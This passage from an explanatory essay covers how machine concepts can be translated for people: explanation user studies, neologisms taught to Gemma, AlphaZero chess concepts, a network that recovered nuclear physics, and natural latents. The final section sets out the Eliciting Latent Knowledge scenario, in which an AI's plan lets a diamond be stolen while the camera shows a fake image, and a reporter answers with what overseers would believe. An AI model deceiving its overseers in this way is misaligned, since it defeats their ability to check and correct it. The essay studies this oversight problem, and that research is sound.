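| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 63.0% | 68.7% | 60.5% | **85.3%** |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 88.8% | 85.5% | 89.4% | **98.1%** |
| Kit fox or red fox | **85.7%** | 79.7% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.8% |

Geng and colleagues divide each figure by the figure without an explanation, which gives VisionLogic "utility" scores of 1.25, 1.10 and 0.98. In the husky task, VisionLogic's explanations cut wrong predictions by more than half, and it did significantly better than all four alternatives. This is good evidence that people can use VisionLogic's regions to discover a bias.

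The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. For otters and beavers, people shown VisionLogic's explanations did significantly better than those shown ACE's or CRAFT's, but not significantly better than those shown none ($p = 0.156$). The VisionLogic group had only 18 people and the group without explanations had 22, and the latter already did so well that there was little room for improvement. For the foxes, the five groups did not differ significantly, and the group without explanations had the highest average. Geng and colleagues note that earlier work found the same for this task.

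Comparing an explanation method only with other methods is not enough to show that it helps people. CRAFT, ACE and the heat maps did worse than no explanation in seven of the nine comparisons. Most of these differences are small and may be due to chance. Still, a method that beat CRAFT by eight points on huskies would be no better than showing people only the pictures and the network's answers.

Of the 531 people recruited, 66 did not pass the screening, which included a question at the end of each round about a picture they had already studied. Geng and colleagues don't report how many of them were in each group. If a confusing kind of explanation made people more likely to fail, the people left in that group would be unusually attentive, and the comparison would be too favourable to that explanation.

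More importantly for translation, the explanations were boxes drawn on pictures, and participants had to work out what the boxes had in common. The experiment therefore tested the regions, not labels such as "fox ears". One participant may have thought "snow" and another "white background", and they could have predicted the network's answers equally well. Participants also had to predict only the final answer, so someone could learn that snow means "wolf" without knowing what any single predicate responds to.

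### Separating readers' differences from bad labels

Some of these findings are more subjective than others. People choose different words and levels of detail, and the same kind of explanation can be very useful for one task and useless for another. But the five annotators mostly agreed on which regions had a recognisable meaning and which ones belonged together. Whether an explanation helps people predict a network's behaviour is a factual question once the group, the task and the test pictures are chosen.

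Schmid and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility would also work for the label of a single hidden predicate. Researchers would show readers the label, give them new inputs, and ask for which ones the predicate is true. If $s(x)$ is reader $s$'s answer for input $x$, the label's score is

$$C(S, p) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \Pr_x\big[\,s(x) = p(x)\,\big]$$

This counts an error whether it comes from a bad label or from a reader who understands the word differently. Comparing readers helps separate these causes, because disagreement between readers limits their average score. This happened with the two radiologists who outlined the same scans. If two readers differ on a share $d$ of the inputs, their average score can't exceed $1 - d/2$.

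The two readers whose cutoffs for "red" are 0.5 and 0.7 disagree about 20% of the apples, so no predicate labelled "red" can average more than 90% agreement with them. If the label scores 75%, their disagreement accounts for 10 of the missing 25 points. The other 15 come from careless answers or from a poor match between the predicate and what both readers mean by "red". A more precise label, such as "at least half red", might recover some of the 10 points by giving both readers the same cutoff.

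The test needs a comparison group that sees no label, or the label of a different predicate, because readers may guess well without help. It should also use as many inputs where the predicate is true as where it is false, so that someone who always gives the same answer scores 50%. A pathologist might score 90% with "intraepithelial" and a patient 50%, and both scores would correctly measure how well the label works for that reader.

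## Concepts for which people have no word

If no word exists for what a predicate tracks, nobody can choose words for it that suit the reader. Some apparent cases are only gaps in a program's list of labels, as when Mu and Andreas's program had none for vertical rails. In other cases, a predicate might track a pattern that people could learn to recognise but have never noticed, or one that they could not learn at all. Researchers disagree about how common such predicates are, and have mostly argued from examples.

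Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words (neologisms) for machine concepts. They assume that machines and people form different concepts, and they expect even concepts that look shared to differ on closer inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, so that readers don't assume it matches their own.

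One objection is that a longer description in existing words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but say it could be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Their claim is therefore milder than their paper's title suggests. If they are right, a translator could still put every predicate into English, but some translations would be a paragraph long.

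### How a model learns a new word

A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. To teach it a new word $w$, researchers add one embedding $e_w$, put the word into requests such as "Give me a $w$ answer", and adjust only $e_w$ until the model's answers have the intended property. In the simplest version, they solve

$$\min_{e_w}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

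where $x_i$ is a request containing $w$ and $y_i$ is an answer with the property. Hewitt and colleagues preferred a version that also compares each $y_i$ with an answer that lacks it. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

They trained one new word to make Google's Gemma model follow length instructions. In their test, Gemma never produced an answer of the requested length (400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words) without the word, but many of its answers were the right length with it. They trained another word to make answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of success, while random guessing reaches 69% after ten. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

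These demonstrations show that a new word can improve control, but English already has words for length and variety. A third word, "good$_M$", was meant to teach people a concept from the model. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers out of 5 and trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for "extremely good$_M$" answers, Gemma then produced answers with an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$" answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good$_M$, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. This finding is informative about Gemma's ratings, but it can be stated in ordinary English.

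A better candidate comes from a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). One of its new words stands for answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger model, Gemini. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, but only 28% of the time when the researchers showed it five examples instead. People can define this property exactly but can't recognise it by reading an answer, so they don't have the concept in the way they have "beak" or "red".

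### Using a word and knowing what it means

In the follow-up, the researchers also had Gemma answer a questionnaire about what each of its new words meant. Gemini condensed the answers into a description, and the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% means the property was no more common than in Gemma's normal answers, and 100% means it was as common as in the training answers.

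| Property | Trained word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Often uses the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's descriptions of its new words often contain real information, which is surprising because nobody trained it to describe them. But a high score doesn't mean a description is accurate. The one for wrong answers calls for replying with a random word or string of characters, truncating answers and misspelling words. Such replies are bad answers, which is why the description scored 127%, but a person who read it would expect gibberish rather than a fluent answer containing a false fact.

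Some synonyms work on models although people would not choose them. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For an early version of the one-sentence word, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so similar training data may explain why they share this synonym. An auditor who found "lack" as the translation of a predicate would probably misunderstand the predicate completely.

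A model can also use a word without being able to recognise what it stands for. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trained new words to tie harmful behaviour to a prompt that users can't type. In a pilot study, some words were trained only through requests of the form "Give me a $w$ answer". The study then tested whether the model could tell texts with the trait the word stood for from texts without it, and whether it consistently picked the text with more of that trait. These words failed in 11 of 12 cases. Training on direct questions about the word fixed this.

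Their final words had the opposite weakness. Three larger models answered at least 93% of questions correctly when using a word for reckless sports advice to recognise or compare texts. But when the word stood alone as an instruction, it barely made two of the models more likely to give such advice. The models also defined the word poorly. Africa and Holmes collected 90 one-word definitions from each model. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance" (24 times), although it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied", and OLMo's were "entity" and "object".

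The same gap exists for ordinary words. In *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), language models completed short logic exercises after seeing three examples. Adding the name "XOR" helped them much more than adding an exact description of the operation. Adding "XNOR", the name of the opposite operation, didn't help, perhaps because it is about 15 times rarer in print. Both words have equally precise definitions, so the difference must come from what the models learned about each.

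A made-up word is at first no more informative to someone reading a rule than an index number such as "neuron 489". It becomes useful only once people have seen enough examples to apply it to new inputs. Researchers can score the word like any other label, by asking readers when the predicate is true. Readers can do well without being able to define the word.

### Chess ideas taught by example

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal activity and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts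 in AlphaZero that had no human counterpart and tried to teach them to people without naming them.

They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and some worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that separates the good sequence from a bad one:

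$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

$z_t^{+}$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the good sequence, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the bad one. Minimising the sum makes most entries of $v$ zero, so the concept involves few neurons. A $v$ of all zeros satisfies the formula as printed, so in practice there must be some further condition. The direction $v$ is a unit like any other, and its activation in a position is $v \cdot z$.

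Most of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether the direction was easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's activity on its own games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

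Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. The 97.6% doesn't measure how many concepts are beyond people, because many of the candidates were probably noise or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues say that judging the novelty of a chess idea is partly subjective, and they chose their measure to avoid this. But the measure only compares games, so it can label an idea "new" when players already know it but it seldom appears in their games.

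Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each got three or four concepts with four puzzles per concept. They first attempted the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, from 3 to 5 and from 6 to 7. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward.

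Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small given their other figures. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each score changed by a whole number of puzzles and the changes added up to 11, as the average implies, the standard error would be at least 0.32. With an error of 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less clearly.

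The cause of the gain is also unclear, because no comparison group practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows how hard these concepts are to name. A grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them this way. In another puzzle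 for the same concept, White prepares a surprising pawn sacrifice rather than a queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, but no one could say precisely what he had learned.

### A network that matched known physics

In chess the researchers removed what people already knew. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, did the reverse and looked for known theory inside a network. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons $Z$ and neutrons $N$. One such property is binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. Physicists have had an approximate formula for it since 1935:

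$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z)$$

where $A = N + Z$ and the constants $a$ come from measurements. The terms account for the nucleus's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, an imbalance between protons and neutrons, and the tendency of particles to form pairs.

Kitouni and colleagues found the principal components of the last layer before the output, which are the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. They used cosine similarity to compare each component with each physical term across all values of $N$ and $Z$. One component matched the volume term. Another alternated between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. A third formed a staircase that isn't in the formula but closely resembles a correction from the nuclear shell model, a later theory.

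The first match is weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow steadily look alike by this measure. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 and their squares have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The alternating pattern and the staircase are much more specific, so they are better evidence that the network found structure physicists also describe. In the embeddings of $Z$ and $N$, the networks arranged the numbers along a helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predictions much as the volume term does.

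This case is encouraging because nobody had given the network any theory. It also shows how much a translation depends on what the reader already knows. A physicist who knew only the 1935 formula would have seen the staircase but had no term for it. Kitouni and colleagues also used the network's components to search for a new formula. It predicted binding energy better than the old one, but was harder to interpret. They could not easily put what the network had learned beyond the old formula into familiar terms.

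### Hopes for a shared set of concepts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that no explanation could make understandable to people. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that few or none of these matter. The strong form is that people can understand everything important about how a suitable kind of intelligence behaves, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either form, and leave it to others to define which kinds of intelligence are suitable.

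Even the strong form would guarantee only that every important predicate has some explanation, not that the explanation is short, that it suits every reader, or that anyone knows how to find it. The best evidence against the strong form may be predicate 1220. Geng and colleagues turned it on with changes typically too small to notice, so no visible concept matches it on every input. But someone with a computer could still study which pixel changes turn it on, so this is stronger evidence against translation into everyday concepts than against the principle.

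A different hope is that networks and people arrive at the same concepts because they learn about the same world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. The paper also cites Huh et al. (2024), which suggests that modern networks largely converge on similar internal representations. If this convergence extended to people, a dictionary made for one network would largely work for the next.

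But networks could converge with one another without converging with us, as Gemma and Gemini did on "lack". Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between machines' concepts and ours could narrow as machines approach human ability and then widen as they surpass it. AlphaZero gives some support to both views, since many of its concepts match human ones and some apparently don't. Locatello and colleagues' experiments also provide evidence against convergence at the level of single units, because the random seed had a large effect on how well a network's units lined up with the factors behind the data.

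Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation is guaranteed. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's variable must account for everything that links the two observations. Alice can be sure that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, only if it meets two conditions:

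$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition, mediation, means that once $\Lambda$ is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which can be found from any large enough part of the gas and accounts for what distant parts have in common.

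Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are photos of the two sides of a bike. The photos have only the bike's colour in common, and a scratch is visible only in the first. The colour is a natural latent. If Alice uses the combined variable "colour and scratch", it still satisfies mediation, but Bob may use only colour, which doesn't determine whether there is a scratch. The proof that redundancy is necessary works the same way. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each of them alone.

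The theorem is valuable because it identifies concepts that should be translatable between very different minds, and it still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. But natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which is least likely when a machine knows more than its overseers. And it treats variables as equivalent if each can be calculated from the other, however complicated the calculation. Size and brightness are therefore equivalent to the mixed factors $u$ and $v$, so the theorem can guarantee that Alice and Bob share information without guaranteeing that they represent it with the same variables.

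### When overseers have no term for a fact

AI safety researchers worry about a version of this problem in which the missing concept matters to the people in charge. They call it ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding what people care about inside a model that may describe the world quite differently.

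Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one. Suppose one action lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may need to represent the theft to predict the footage, but its overseers see only a diamond that looks safe.

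One could train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal activity, using cases where people know the answer. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases: one that translates what the model represents about the diamond, and one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that answer. They disagree only when people are wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply correct training answers. This is the same problem as with "dog" and "grass", except that the labellers would mislabel the photo needed to tell the two apart.

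People have words for a stolen diamond and a fake picture. In the harder version of the problem, the model might predict the footage using variables its overseers have no words for, and it might not represent the diamond as a separate object. A hidden predicate could then be true exactly when something had gone wrong, even though every label on the overseers' list described it poorly.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) made an early attempt to solve this formally. Suppose a system assigns a value $U(s)$ to every state $s$ in its old model of the world and then adopts a new model. The proposal is to find probabilities $\phi(s \mid s')$ that connect each new state $s'$ to old ones, and to carry the values over:

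$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s)$$

If "diamond safe" is worth 1, "diamond gone" is worth 0, and a new state corresponds to "diamond safe" with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 0.3. The probabilities should depend only on how the two models work, not on the names people give their states. As a result, this method can't distinguish states that play interchangeable roles, such as true and false for the inputs of an XOR rule.

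Teaching by example, as with the grandmasters, is also harder here. People accept AlphaZero's strange chess moves as correct because they can see that it wins. If an AI showed its overseers a hundred plans for the vault and labeled some as dangerous, they would need a way to check the labels without relying on the camera or the AI.
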